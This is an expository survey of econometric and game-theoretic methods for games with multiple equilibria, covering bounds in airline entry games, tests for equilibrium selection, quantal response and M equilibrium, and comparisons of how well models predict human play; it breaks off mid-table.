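An economist who doesn't want to assume a selection rule can keep every set of payoffs that fits the data under some rule. "Only firm 1 enters" is an equilibrium when u₁ is above 0.3 and u₂ is below firm 2's threshold against a rival, b₂. These conditions hold with probability 0.7 × b₂, and the outcome can't occur more often than that. Since it occurs in 49 percent of markets, b₂ must be at least 0.70. Only firm 2 enters in 33 percent of markets, so by the same reasoning b₁ must be at least 0.47. Both firms enter in 9 percent of markets, which adds the condition (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) = 0.09.

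Together these conditions imply that a rival's entry reduces firm 1's payoff by 0.17 to 0.40 and firm 2's by 0.40 to 0.53. These ranges contain both the true losses and the incorrect losses implied by the equal-shares rule, because both are consistent with the data. Economists call such payoffs partially identified. Data from more markets would reduce the sampling error in the four frequencies, but even infinitely many markets would still leave these ranges.

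In games with more firms, Ciliberto and Tamer calculate the bounds by simulation. For each trial set of payoffs, they repeatedly draw the unobserved part of every firm's profit and list all the pure equilibria of each resulting game. An outcome's lower bound is the share of draws in which it is the only equilibrium, and its upper bound is the share in which it is an equilibrium, whether or not there are others. They keep the trial payoffs if the observed frequencies lie between the bounds, allowing for sampling error.

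These separate bounds leave out some information. In the two-firm game, each firm could be the only entrant in up to 49 percent of markets, but the two shares cannot both be 49 percent, because only 82 percent of markets have exactly one entrant. Bounds that use every implication of the model are called sharp.

### Airline routes in the United States

Ciliberto and Tamer applied their method to 2,742 US routes in the second quarter of 2001. The players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized national airlines, and a group of small low-cost ones. Each player either served a route or did not, so each route had 64 possible outcomes. Profits depended on features of the route, such as the size of the cities, and of the airline, such as how many other routes it flew from the same airports.

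In a version where every airline has the same effect on its rivals, as in Berry's earlier work, 84 percent of routes had equilibria that differed in which airlines entered, but none had equilibria that differed in how many. When the effects could differ between airlines, 52 percent of routes had equilibria with different numbers of entrants, so predicting only the number of entrants would not have worked.

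The estimated effects differed across airlines. On the model's scale, American's presence lowered other airlines' profits by between 8.8 and 10.9, and the presence of small low-cost airlines lowered them by between 14.6 and 19.6. Assuming equal effects also distorted other estimates. For example, the estimated effect of a route's length on profit was between 4.4 and 7.0 under that assumption, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 without it.

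The model's fit is hard to judge. The observed outcome was among the predicted equilibria on about a third of the routes. Selten's measure would subtract from this hit rate the average share of the 64 outcomes that the predictions contained.

Ciliberto and Tamer also used the model to forecast the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Love Field, an airport in Dallas. They predicted that repeal would reduce the share of Love Field's 93 routes with no airline by 62 to 65 percentage points. This range is narrow partly because the probability of an empty route doesn't depend on which equilibrium is selected. When rivals reduce each other's profits, if no airline serves a route in one equilibrium, that route has no other pure equilibrium.

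Forecasts for particular airlines were less secure. In one version of the model, repeal raised the highest possible probability of some route outcome that included small low-cost airlines by 36 to 42 percentage points. In another, which assumed that the unobserved parts of the airlines' profits were unrelated, the increase was 84 to 87 points. The choice of statistical assumptions affected this forecast far more than the range of payoffs within either version did.

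After Congress partly repealed the law in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting service from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old limits. This agrees with the direction of the forecast but doesn't test its size. The model also treats each airline's network as fixed, although a large change in the law might lead airlines to redesign them. In a later paper, *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer estimated entry and pricing together and found that ignoring how airlines choose their routes biases estimates of how passengers respond to fares.

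### Whether the bounds are too wide to be useful

This approach may be of little use if the range it gives includes very different payoffs. In the two-firm game, the range for the probability that only firm 1 enters is as wide as the probability of a contested market, (b − a)², where b − a is the loss from a rival's entry. If the loss is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the range is 1 percentage point wide instead of 16. Bounds are therefore widest where firms affect each other most, which is often where economists most want an answer.

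Differences between markets can narrow the ranges. Suppose that firm 2 is certain to enter routes from its main airport. Firm 1 then faces an ordinary decision with no multiple equilibria, and if it enters 30 percent of these markets, b₁ must be exactly 0.7. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that the payoffs in a two-firm game can be determined exactly if each firm's profit depends on something that doesn't directly affect the other's and that varies widely enough. In their airline data, they use the extra distance a passenger would travel through an airline's nearest hub. This distance doesn't vary enough to give exact answers, but many of the resulting ranges are narrow enough to establish that one airline's presence hurts another. Other ranges are wide, such as the one for the correlation between the unobserved profits of American and the small low-cost airlines, which runs from −0.22 to 0.75.

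The economist can also assume something weaker than a full selection rule. Assuming that firm 1 gets at least half of the contested markets, for example, narrows the range for its loss from a rival from 0.17–0.40 to 0.26–0.40. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) gives a general way to add such restrictions, such as that firms select the two pure equilibria symmetrically. It calculates sharp bounds for a two-firm entry game that allows mixed equilibria, and can approximate the calculation as closely as desired with linear programming, which is standard and fast.

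### Signs of several equilibria in the data

Even when a game has several equilibria, firms in every market may play the same one. If they do, the economist can estimate the payoffs without modeling how an equilibrium is selected. In *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, de Paula and Tang (2012) developed a way to check whether players use the same equilibrium in every market, for games in which each player has private information about its own payoff.

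Their test assumes that the players' private information is independent once the economist has accounted for the observed conditions. Within any single equilibrium, the players' actions are then independent too. If players play different equilibria in different markets, pooling the markets makes their actions correlated.

Suppose two radio stations each decide whether to run commercials at five minutes to the hour. In half the cities, each station independently does so with probability 0.8, and in the other half with probability 0.2. Over all cities, each station runs commercials at that minute half the time, so if their choices were independent overall, both would do so 25 percent of the time. But both do so 64 percent of the time in the first group and 4 percent in the second, or 34 percent overall. From this positive correlation we can infer both that there is more than one equilibrium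 and that the stations prefer to run commercials at the same time. A negative correlation would mean that they prefer to run them at different times.

de Paula and Tang applied the test to the three largest stations in each American radio market, using records that Andrew Sweeting had collected for 59 days in 2001. They rejected a single equilibrium for the hours from 4 to 6 p.m., with positive correlations, but not for the hours starting at noon and 9 p.m. This fits what Sweeting had found with stronger assumptions. Drivers tend to change stations when commercials start, so stations lose fewer listeners if they all have commercials at once. The evidence was clearest in the smallest third of markets.

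A shared cause that the economist can't see, such as a news event that delays every station's commercials, would also produce a correlation. De Paula and Tang therefore repeated the test with each station's choices taken from a different day, assuming that each city stays in the same equilibrium from day to day. They still found signs of several equilibria between 4 and 6 p.m. This deals with causes that last a day, but unrecorded permanent differences between cities could still produce a correlation.

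The test would also fail in the two-firm entry game, where the firms know each other's numbers. When firm 1 gets every contested market, it enters 58 percent of markets and firm 2 enters 42 percent. If their entry decisions were independent, both would enter about 24 percent of markets, but both enter only 9 percent, even though the selection rule never changes.

Detecting several equilibria doesn't reveal what they are. Two stations' choices give three independent frequencies, but a mixture of two equilibria has five unknowns: each station's probability in each equilibrium, and the share of cities playing the first equilibrium. De Paula and Tang show that with two players, the payoffs can't be recovered from such a mixture without further assumptions.

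### Rejecting a model without knowing the selection rule

Cooper, in *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*, asks whether models with several equilibria have falsifiable predictions. The entry game does, because with the original payoffs no selection rule can make firm 1 the only entrant in more than 49 percent of markets. If the payoffs are unknown but the same for both firms, and 9 percent of markets have no firm and 9 percent have two, the limit is still 49 percent. A share of 60 percent in a large sample would be grounds to reject the model.

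Echenique and Komunjer (2009), in *Testing Models With Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, found a test for outcomes that vary continuously, such as prices. It applies when an increase in one variable pushes the lowest and highest equilibria up. Their example is Japan's "voluntary" limit on its car exports, which they model as a rise in the foreign firm's costs. In a version with two firms, the home firm's price has three equilibrium values:

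| | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the export limit | 2.03 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| With the export limit | 2.07 | 2.62 | 3.20 |

The export limit raises the lowest and highest equilibrium prices but lowers the middle one. If firms usually play the middle equilibrium, the average price falls even though costs have risen, so a fall in the average can't refute the model. Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes found a puzzling negative association between the export limit and car prices. Echenique and Komunjer suggest multiple equilibria as a possible explanation.

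The extremes of the price distribution are more informative. Unobserved differences between firms spread prices out around each equilibrium, and the very highest prices come almost entirely from the highest equilibrium. If large unobserved differences are rare enough, even a small rise in that equilibrium makes extremely high prices many times more common. This increase outweighs any change in how often firms play that equilibrium, as long as they sometimes do. So sufficiently high percentiles of price must rise under the export limit, whatever the selection rule. By a similar argument, sufficiently low percentiles must rise too. If either falls, something in the model is wrong.

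The theorem doesn't specify how high the percentile must be. If the 95th percentile falls, a defender of the model can say that the test should have used the 99th. Extreme percentiles also require a lot of data and are sensitive to recording errors. The test works best when the explanatory variable takes only a few values, with many observations for each, as when economists compare prices with and without a policy.

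### Confidence intervals and models that are slightly wrong

Ordinary confidence intervals are based on the assumption that all markets follow the same statistical process, or at least that differences between them are limited. This assumption may be false if firms in different markets settle on equilibria for different and unknown reasons. In *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, Kaido and Zhang (2025) developed a test that remains valid even if every market has its own rule for selecting an equilibrium.

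They split the markets into two halves and use one to estimate the payoffs. They then compare how well these estimates and the hypothesis being tested explain the other half. This comparison needs a single likelihood for each, so they calculate the pair that makes the two hardest to tell apart. They repeat the process with the halves swapped, combine the results, and reject the hypothesis if the estimates fit better by more than a fixed threshold. The test keeps the rate of false rejections below the chosen level in samples of any size. However, splitting the data and using a cautious threshold reduce statistical power, which widens the confidence intervals.

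Economists usually want an interval for one quantity, such as American's effect on Delta, which is difficult to get in a model with dozens of unknowns. *Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) provides a method for models whose bounds are linear in the unknowns. The same method tests whether any values satisfy the bounds.

All of these intervals assume that the rest of the model is right, and they can be too narrow if it isn't. Suppose that firm 1 needs u above 0.2 to enter alone and firm 2 needs u above 0.45, but the economist assumes 0.3 for both. A rival's entry again costs each firm 0.40, and the firms share the contested markets equally. Neither firm enters in 9 percent of markets, both do in 6 percent, only firm 1 does in 60 percent and only firm 2 does in 25 percent. The economist will conclude that a rival costs firm 2 between 0.56 and 0.61, which excludes the true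 value of 0.40. The correct thresholds would have given a range of 0.30 to 0.44, which includes the true value but looks less informative because it is wider.

Kaido and Molinari warn that readers may mistake this kind of narrowness for a sign that the data are informative. They cite work by Donald Andrews and Soonwoo Kwon showing that statistical tests often fail to detect the errors that cause it. Sometimes no payoffs satisfy the bounds. In one of Kaido and Molinari's examples, an entry game much like this one, profits depend on a feature of the market that the economist's data sometimes record wrongly. No payoffs fit the exact frequencies, however rare these recording errors are.

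For each trial set of payoffs, their method finds the selection rule that brings the model's predictions closest to the data. It then keeps the payoffs with the smallest remaining gap. Some payoffs are always kept, and in the example with recording errors, the set of kept payoffs changes only gradually as errors become more common. In simulations, the method ran 228 to 3,564 times faster than an established alternative.

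But the method can't help the economist who assumed 0.3 for both firms. That model fits all four frequencies exactly, so the method picks the same wrong payoffs as the closest fit. Only outside evidence about the firms' costs, or data from markets in which those costs differ, could reveal the mistake.

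## Replacing the set of equilibria with a probability distribution

Economists who compute bounds accept that equilibrium theory gives only a set of possible outcomes, and they avoid guessing how likely each one is. By contrast, Wolpert (2005) argues in *A Predictive Theory of Games* that a forecaster has to assign a probability to every way of playing the game, not only to the equilibria.

### Prediction as statistical inference

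Wolpert treats predicting a game as an ordinary problem in statistics. The forecaster knows the payoffs, and perhaps something about the players, and wants to infer the strategy profile, which lists the mixed strategy each player will use. Wolpert sees no reason why methods that work for other physical systems shouldn't apply to people playing a game.

His next premise is that inference from incomplete information should produce a probability distribution. He relies on Richard Cox, who argued that anyone who expresses plausibility in numbers must follow the rules of probability, and on Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that a consistent decision-maker acts on probabilities. These axioms concern how a forecaster should reason, so an experiment cannot refute them as it could refute equilibrium, which is a hypothesis about how players behave.

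A set of equilibria is not a probability distribution, because it leaves out the relative probabilities of the equilibria. It also implicitly gives every other profile a probability of zero. In battle of the sexes, only three of the infinitely many profiles are Nash equilibria. Taken literally, the theory rules out a row player who goes to Bach 99 percent of the time while the column player always goes there.

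Wolpert concludes that a forecaster should start from a distribution over all profiles. A forecaster who needs a single prediction should choose the one with the lowest expected loss, where a loss function measures how bad each possible error would be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the pair will both go to Bach with probability 0.6 and both to Stravinsky with probability 0.4, and must predict how many of them will attend the Bach concert. If the loss is the size of the error, the best prediction is two. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction is 1.2, even though that number cannot occur. The best prediction depends on the forecaster's purpose as well as on the game, and Wolpert considers the long search for a rule that picks out the right equilibrium unnecessary.

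The complaint about zero probabilities is fair if the theory is taken literally, but most analysts treat equilibrium as an approximation and allow for some error around it. The premise that a forecaster needs a distribution is more controversial. Wolpert acknowledges that some statisticians start from other axioms, and that badly chosen initial probabilities can give bad results. In the previous section's entry game, for example, an economist who assumed that the two firms were equally likely to get a contested market had a consistent distribution, but it led her to the wrong payoffs. Cox's and Savage's axioms require a forecaster to have a distribution but don't determine which one.

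### Uncertainty between two equilibria

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a pair will play one of the two pure equilibria of battle of the sexes and considers them equally likely. The forecast gives probability 1/2 to both going to Bach, 1/2 to both going to Stravinsky, and zero to their going to different concerts. Each player goes to Bach half the time, but neither player's even split is a best response to the other's. The row player would expect a payoff of 1 from Bach and 0.5 from Stravinsky against a column player who independently chose Bach half the time, so the row player should always go to Bach. Likewise, the column player should always go to Stravinsky.

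The players act independently within each equilibrium, but their actions are correlated in the forecast. Wolpert, in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game*, explains that one player's move is evidence about which equilibrium the pair is playing, and so about the other player's move. A forecaster who simply multiplied the two 50 percent figures would predict a miss half the time, although the original assumptions imply that misses never happen. If ten pairs settle on equilibria independently of one another and all ten meet, the correct forecast gives that result a probability 1,024 times as high as the forecast that treats the players as independent.

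The correct forecast is an average of Nash equilibria, so it is a correlated equilibrium. The correlation reflects only the forecaster's uncertainty about which equilibrium the players will play. No mediator needs to toss a coin, and both players may already know which equilibrium it will be.

Wolpert's 2005 abstract makes a much stronger claim, that in many games no distribution can be confined to Nash equilibria, so an outside analyst should never predict an equilibrium. The argument in the article doesn't establish this. Wolpert assumes there that the distribution is confined to Nash equilibria, and such a distribution is possible in battle of the sexes. He then shows that the average of several equilibria is generally not an equilibrium. This requires at least two equilibria that have positive probability and are not interchangeable in Nash's sense. If the pair always follow a known custom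 of going to Bach, the forecast is the Bach equilibrium. Ruling out an equilibrium prediction also requires that the forecaster want to report the average. A forecaster who gains only by naming the exact profile should name the most probable equilibrium.

In the same article, Wolpert separately argues that rational players who have never interacted can end up playing outside equilibrium. Each expects the others to play some equilibrium but doesn't know which, so each chooses the best response to the average over the possible equilibria. In his example, one action yields 10 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second, another yields 0 and 10, and a third yields 9 in both. If the equilibria seem equally likely, the third action is best, even though it isn't part of either equilibrium.

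In battle of the sexes, two such players would always miss each other, because the row player would go to Bach and the column player to Stravinsky. This is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, but the argument relies on each player averaging over the equilibria without realising that the other is doing the same. A row player who realised this would expect the column player to go to Stravinsky and would go there too.

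### Weighting profiles by their entropy

To choose a distribution, Wolpert starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of a mixed strategy is −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the probabilities of the player's actions. It is zero for a definite action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A profile's entropy S is the total for all the players, and before considering the payoffs, Wolpert gives each profile a probability density proportional to

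exp(αS),

where α is zero or a positive number. In a 2×2 game with α = 1, a profile in which both players mix evenly has four times the density of one in which both take definite actions.

This distribution is meant to assume as little as possible beyond what the forecaster knows. Wolpert points to the success of entropy methods in statistical physics and image reconstruction. But physicists usually apply these methods to enormous numbers of particles, so the methods' success is weak evidence that they would work for two people choosing a concert. Wolpert uses the distribution as a starting point and doesn't insist that it is the best one.

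Its effect on battle of the sexes is not encouraging. Suppose the forecaster considers only the three equilibria and weights them by exp(αS). The pure equilibria have zero entropy, while the mixed one has entropy of about 1.27. With α = 1, the mixed equilibrium gets 64 percent of the probability and each pure one 18 percent, so the forecaster expects 36 percent of pairs to miss each other. With α = 5, the mixed equilibrium gets 99.7 percent. (Wolpert works a similar example but counts only one player's entropy, which gives the mixed equilibrium less weight.)

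Wolpert favours such equilibria because he thinks most learning processes should find a spread-out equilibrium more easily than a definite one, which resembles a small hole on a golf course. In battle of the sexes, however, learning leads away from the mixed equilibrium and toward the pure ones. Wolpert describes how to check the weights by pairing many learning programs at random, letting them play repeatedly, keeping the pairs that reach an equilibrium, and counting how often each equilibrium occurs.

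The weights also depend on how the forecaster describes the game. Wolpert's distribution makes every action equally likely before payoffs are taken into account, so listing "Bach by bus" and "Bach by train" as separate actions raises the initial probability of Bach from 1/2 to 2/3. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for selecting an equilibrium has a similar weakness.

### Quantal response equilibrium

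Another way to give every action a positive probability is to assume that players make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium. In its most common form, called logit, a player chooses action a with probability

exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff and the sum covers all the player's actions. The number λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing a best response. The model is an equilibrium because players calculate expected payoffs from the probabilities with which others actually choose, mistakes included.

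McKelvey and Palfrey derived the formula by adding a random private amount to each action's payoff. Harsanyi's purification theorem uses the same device, but with amounts that shrink toward zero.

Consider matching pennies with the row player's prize doubled to two dollars when both coins show heads. Let p and q again be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. Heads pays the row player 5q − 2 more than tails on average, and it pays the column player 2 − 4p more. If both players have the same λ, then

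p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 2))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 4p))).

These equations have no neat solution, but a computer can solve them for any λ:

| λ | Row shows heads | Column shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 40.8% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 40.1% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 40.0% |

For every positive λ, the row player favours the side with the larger prize, as people did in Goeree and Holt's experiments.

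Quantal response equilibrium doesn't remove the problem of choosing among equilibria. In battle of the sexes with λ = 1, it has one solution, in which each player goes to his or her favourite concert 57 percent of the time. With λ = 3, it has three solutions, and the model doesn't assign probabilities to them. In the first, the row player goes to Bach 99.6 percent of the time and the column player 95.1 percent. The second is the mirror image, with both players usually going to Stravinsky. In the third, each player goes to his or her favourite 61.5 percent of the time.

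One could start at λ = 0 and follow the solution as λ rises, which leads to a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In battle of the sexes, this path ends at the mixed equilibrium, as we should expect from a rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the players alike.

### Combining entropy with limited rationality

Wolpert's forecast takes payoffs into account by requiring each player to earn, on average, what a logit player with a given λ would earn against the same opponents. With three or more actions, many mixtures can earn the same average payoff, so this requirement is weaker than requiring logit play. Among the profiles that meet the requirement, the forecast assigns higher probability to those with higher entropy.

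In a 2×2 game, however, only one of a player's mixtures earns a given average payoff, unless both actions pay the same. A forecaster who knows each player's λ is therefore left with a few profiles, which are the quantal response equilibria and possibly some profiles in which one player is exactly indifferent. Larger games leave more profiles, but each player must still satisfy an equation, so the allowed profiles have zero volume in the space of all profiles. This was one of Wolpert's complaints about equilibrium. To spread the forecast over every profile, the forecaster must also be uncertain about λ, and the forecast then depends on how probable the forecaster considers each λ.

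In larger games, quantal response equilibria are not generally the most probable profiles under Wolpert's theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player has the highest-entropy strategy that meets the requirement when the others' strategies are fixed. But changing one player's strategy alters the others' expected payoffs, so maximising each player's entropy separately does not necessarily maximise the entropy of the whole profile. Bono and Wolpert (2009) show in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a noncooperative game* that the most probable profiles are close to quantal response equilibria in some games.

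Wolpert developed the later form of the theory with the economist James Bono. Wolpert and Bono (2014), in *Distribution-valued Solution Concepts*, combine a probability density over all profiles with the forecaster's loss function to get one best prediction for any game. They illustrate the method with two firms that each choose how much to produce, and emphasise its value to a regulator who must choose the rules. In battle of the sexes, for example, the players' combined payoff is 3 in each pure equilibrium and 4/3 in the mixed one, so a regulator must weight the equilibria to compare the game's expected payoff with another game's. The entropy weights for α = 1 give an expected payoff of 1.93, which is only as reliable as the weights themselves.

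*Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* (Wolpert and Bono, 2013) replaces entropy with probabilistic versions of axioms that Nash used to select a single agreement. Its model gives a positive probability to every agreement that leaves all sides better off than no agreement, because experiments never produce just one outcome.

### Whether quantal response equilibrium can fail a test

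Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok published a serious objection to quantal response equilibrium in 2008. They proved that the model can reproduce any frequencies in any single game if the analyst can freely choose the distribution of the private amounts. In that case, a good fit would not be evidence for the model.

For example, suppose that in the game with the doubled prize, row players show heads 20 percent of the time and column players 80 percent. Heads then pays row players two dollars more than tails on average, yet they usually choose tails. An analyst can explain this by assuming that tails gives them a private bonus of 3 dollars 80 percent of the time and a private loss of 12 dollars otherwise. These amounts average zero, and row players who choose the option with the higher total payoff choose tails exactly 80 percent of the time. The column players' choices need no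 such assumption, because they fit the logit formula with λ of about 1.16.

The logit formula is much less flexible because it fixes the shape of the distribution and leaves only λ free. An analyst can also test the more general model by requiring the same distribution of private amounts in several games, since a distribution chosen to fit one game may not fit another.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey had already replied in 2005 to an earlier version of the objection. Their regular quantal response equilibrium places conditions on how players respond to payoffs. Every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs. Players choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises, and they choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. An analyst doesn't have to assume a particular formula for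 the probabilities.

With the doubled prize, these conditions exclude most results. Suppose row players showed heads half the time or less. Heads would then pay column players at least as much as tails, so column players would show heads at least half the time. But then heads would pay row players more than tails, so row players would show it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row players must therefore show heads more than half the time, and column players less than half. Column players must also show heads more than 40 percent of the time, because otherwise heads would not pay row players more than tails and row players would not favour it.

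The allowed results form a rectangle, with the row player between 50 and 100 percent and the column player between 40 and 50 percent. The rectangle contains 5 percent of the possible pairs of frequencies and excludes the 20 and 80 percent in the example. The Nash equilibrium is at one corner. The rectangles for Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games are larger, with 19 and 20 percent of the possible pairs, and each contains the observed result. In ordinary matching pennies, the conditions allow only the Nash equilibrium.

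### Using play to rule out equilibria

In *Empirical equilibrium*, Velez and Brown (2019) use a similar condition to decide which Nash equilibria are plausible. They call a profile weakly payoff monotone if, whenever a player chooses one action more often than another, the more frequent action has a higher expected payoff. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with weakly payoff monotone profiles arbitrarily close to it. Play that satisfies the condition cannot get arbitrarily close to any other Nash equilibrium.

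Most earlier refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude every weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Velez and Brown object that people regularly choose such actions in experiments, and that researchers have found similar behaviour in real decisions about schools and careers.

Suppose Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Ann gets 1 if she chooses Top and Bob chooses Left, and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, whatever Ann does. In every Nash equilibrium Bob chooses Right, which leaves Ann indifferent, so she may choose Top with any probability. Bottom is weakly dominated, and the usual refinements require Ann to choose Top for certain.

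Empirical equilibrium requires only that she choose Top at least half the time. If Bob occasionally chooses Left by mistake, Top has a slightly higher expected payoff, so under weak payoff monotonicity she cannot choose Bottom more often than Top. But she can favour Top by any amount, because the condition doesn't limit how much more often she chooses the better action.

Velez and Brown prove that the empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular quantal response equilibria as players come closer to choosing best responses. Researchers who find that a regular quantal response model fits their data can therefore rule out play settling at any other Nash equilibrium. This rules out none of the equilibria in battle of the sexes, because all three are empirical equilibria.

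### M equilibrium

Regular quantal response equilibrium still assumes that players know the probabilities of one another's actions. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) doubt that people who make mistakes would know these probabilities. In the logit model, players would have to know the solution of equations that even a perfectly rational person could solve only approximately. They might instead learn the right beliefs from experience, but the model also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, and Goeree and Louis argue that any experiment that asks people for their beliefs will refute this.

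Their alternative, M equilibrium, uses only rankings. Players more often choose the actions they believe pay more. Their beliefs may be wrong, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as the actual payoffs. In the matching-pennies game with the doubled prize, a row player may believe that the column player shows heads 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 45 percent, because heads is the better choice in both cases.

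An M equilibrium has no λ to estimate and consists of a set of choice probabilities and a set of beliefs that support them. In this game, the set of choices is the same rectangle as for regular quantal response equilibrium. The row player may have any belief above 40 percent, and the column player any belief above 50 percent.

Battle of the sexes has three M equilibria:

| M equilibrium | Row goes to Bach | Column goes to Bach | Share of possible frequencies |
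|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour Bach | 67–100% | 50–100% | 16.7% |
| Both favour Stravinsky | 0–50% | 0–33% | 16.7% |
| Each favours the preferred concert | 50–67% | 33–50% | 2.8% |

One Nash equilibrium lies inside or on the edge of each set. M equilibrium can therefore allow small departures from a Nash equilibrium, which resolves one of Wolpert's complaints. It doesn't resolve the other, because it gives no probabilities for the three sets. It also allows 36 percent of all frequencies, which makes it fairly easy to satisfy, although Goeree and Louis prove that the sets shrink quickly as the number of players or actions grows.

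Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium with five versions of an asymmetric matching-pennies game. They chose the payoffs so that several theories, including Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium, each made the same prediction for all five versions, but people's choices differed substantially across them. People's stated beliefs also varied from person to person and didn't match how others chose. This is strong evidence against the assumption of correct, shared beliefs, but weaker evidence for M equilibrium, which could accommodate the differences because it predicts a range of choice frequencies.

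Goeree and Louis also ran experiments with 3×3 games that have a single Nash equilibrium, which is pure, but several M equilibria. Quantal response equilibrium also gives a single prediction in these games. But people's choices and beliefs showed the kind of coordination problem expected in a game with several equilibria.

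## How well equilibrium predicts compared with other models

Quantal response equilibrium fits many experiments better than Nash equilibrium does, but it has a parameter, λ, that an analyst can tune to the data. A model with enough such parameters can fit one experiment closely and predict the next one badly. For a fairer comparison, researchers tune each model on some of the data and score it on the rest.

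### Scoring models on new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared Nash equilibrium with five other models on data pooled from ten earlier studies, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They divided the games at random into ten parts, tuned each model to the choices in nine parts, and calculated the likelihood of the choices in the tenth under that model. Each part served as the test once, and they ran the whole procedure ten times with a new division each time. All the choices in a game stayed in the same part, so a model could not do well on a game just because it had been tuned to that game.

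A model's rank on the data used for tuning was a poor guide to its rank on the test data. The two ranks matched only 45 percent of the time, and one variant fell from fifth to fourteenth.

### Two repairs to Nash equilibrium

In 82 percent of the 142 games, at least one person chose an action that has probability zero in every equilibrium. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of all the choices in it, so one such choice makes the likelihood zero, however well the equilibrium predicts everyone else. The usual fix is to add an error term by assuming that each player follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random.

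The size of ε matters a great deal. Suppose that 70 of 100 people choose the equilibrium action in a game with two actions. If ε is 0.6, the equilibrium action has a predicted probability of 0.7, and the data are about 3,700 times as probable as under random guessing. If ε is 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.9, and the data are about 1,300 times less probable than under random guessing, because each of the 30 other choices had a predicted probability of only 0.1. An equilibrium that most people follow can therefore predict worse than random guessing if ε is too small. Wright and Leyton-Brown avoided this by estimating ε from the games they used for tuning.

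The second fix is a rule for games with several equilibria. Wright and Leyton-Brown computed all the equilibria of each game and reported the score of the one that best fitted the test data, the score of the one that fitted worst, and the average over all of them. The best score is only an upper bound on predictive performance, because nobody could have known in advance which equilibrium would fit best.

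### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Two of the rival models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to players one level below.

In battle of the sexes, a level-1 player expects the other person to choose at random, as a level-0 player does, and so goes to their own favourite concert. A level-2 player expects the other person to go to their own favourite, and so goes there too. If 20 percent of people are at level 0, 50 percent at level 1 and 30 percent at level 2, each person goes to their preferred concert 60 percent of the time, and pairs meet 48 percent of the time. The model gives one probability for each outcome without a rule for selecting an equilibrium, but a forecaster has to know or estimate the share of people at each level.

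Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004. In this model, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the only unknown is the average level, τ. Quantal level-k adds the noisy responses of quantal response equilibrium to a level-k model.

### Results from ten studies

Quantal level-k was the best predictor overall. When Nash equilibrium was given an error term and averaged over equilibria, it predicted worse than all five other models on the pooled data and on eight of the ten individual studies. Even the upper bound on Nash equilibrium's performance was significantly below quantal level-k's performance on the pooled data and on six of the studies.

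One of the ten was Goeree and Holt's study. Half of its games are "treasures", in which people behave much as equilibrium predicts. In those games the best-fitting equilibria predicted better than quantal level-k, but the average over equilibria was still poor. So even when the experimenters had picked games that suited equilibrium, its success depended on knowing which equilibrium to use.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also split the 142 games by the kind of equilibrium they have:

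| Equilibria in the game | Games | Choices | Nash equilibrium compared with the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, pure | 51 | 4,687 | Most rivals predict significantly better |
| One, mixed | 21 | 1,387 | Most rivals predict significantly better |
| Several | 70 | 7,789 | Depends on which equilibrium the analyst picks |

In the games with several equilibria, the scores of at least two of the simpler models fell between those of the best and worst choices of equilibrium. Whether Nash equilibrium predicted better or worse than those models therefore depended entirely on the rule used to select an equilibrium.

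### Thousands of 2×2 games

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger dataset of 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and had people choose in both roles, which makes 2,416 game instances. Each person played 20 different games, with a new opponent each time, and saw no results until the end.

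Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, the share of the predictable variation it captures. Random guessing marked zero, and a neural network trained on the same kind of data marked 100 percent. Nash equilibrium scored 22 percent. A model in which people dislike risk and respond noisily to an opponent who chooses at random scored 82 percent. The supplement to the study's 2024 preprint, where Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent, gives the errors behind such scores:

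| Model | Mean squared error | R² | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0875 | 0.00 | 0% |
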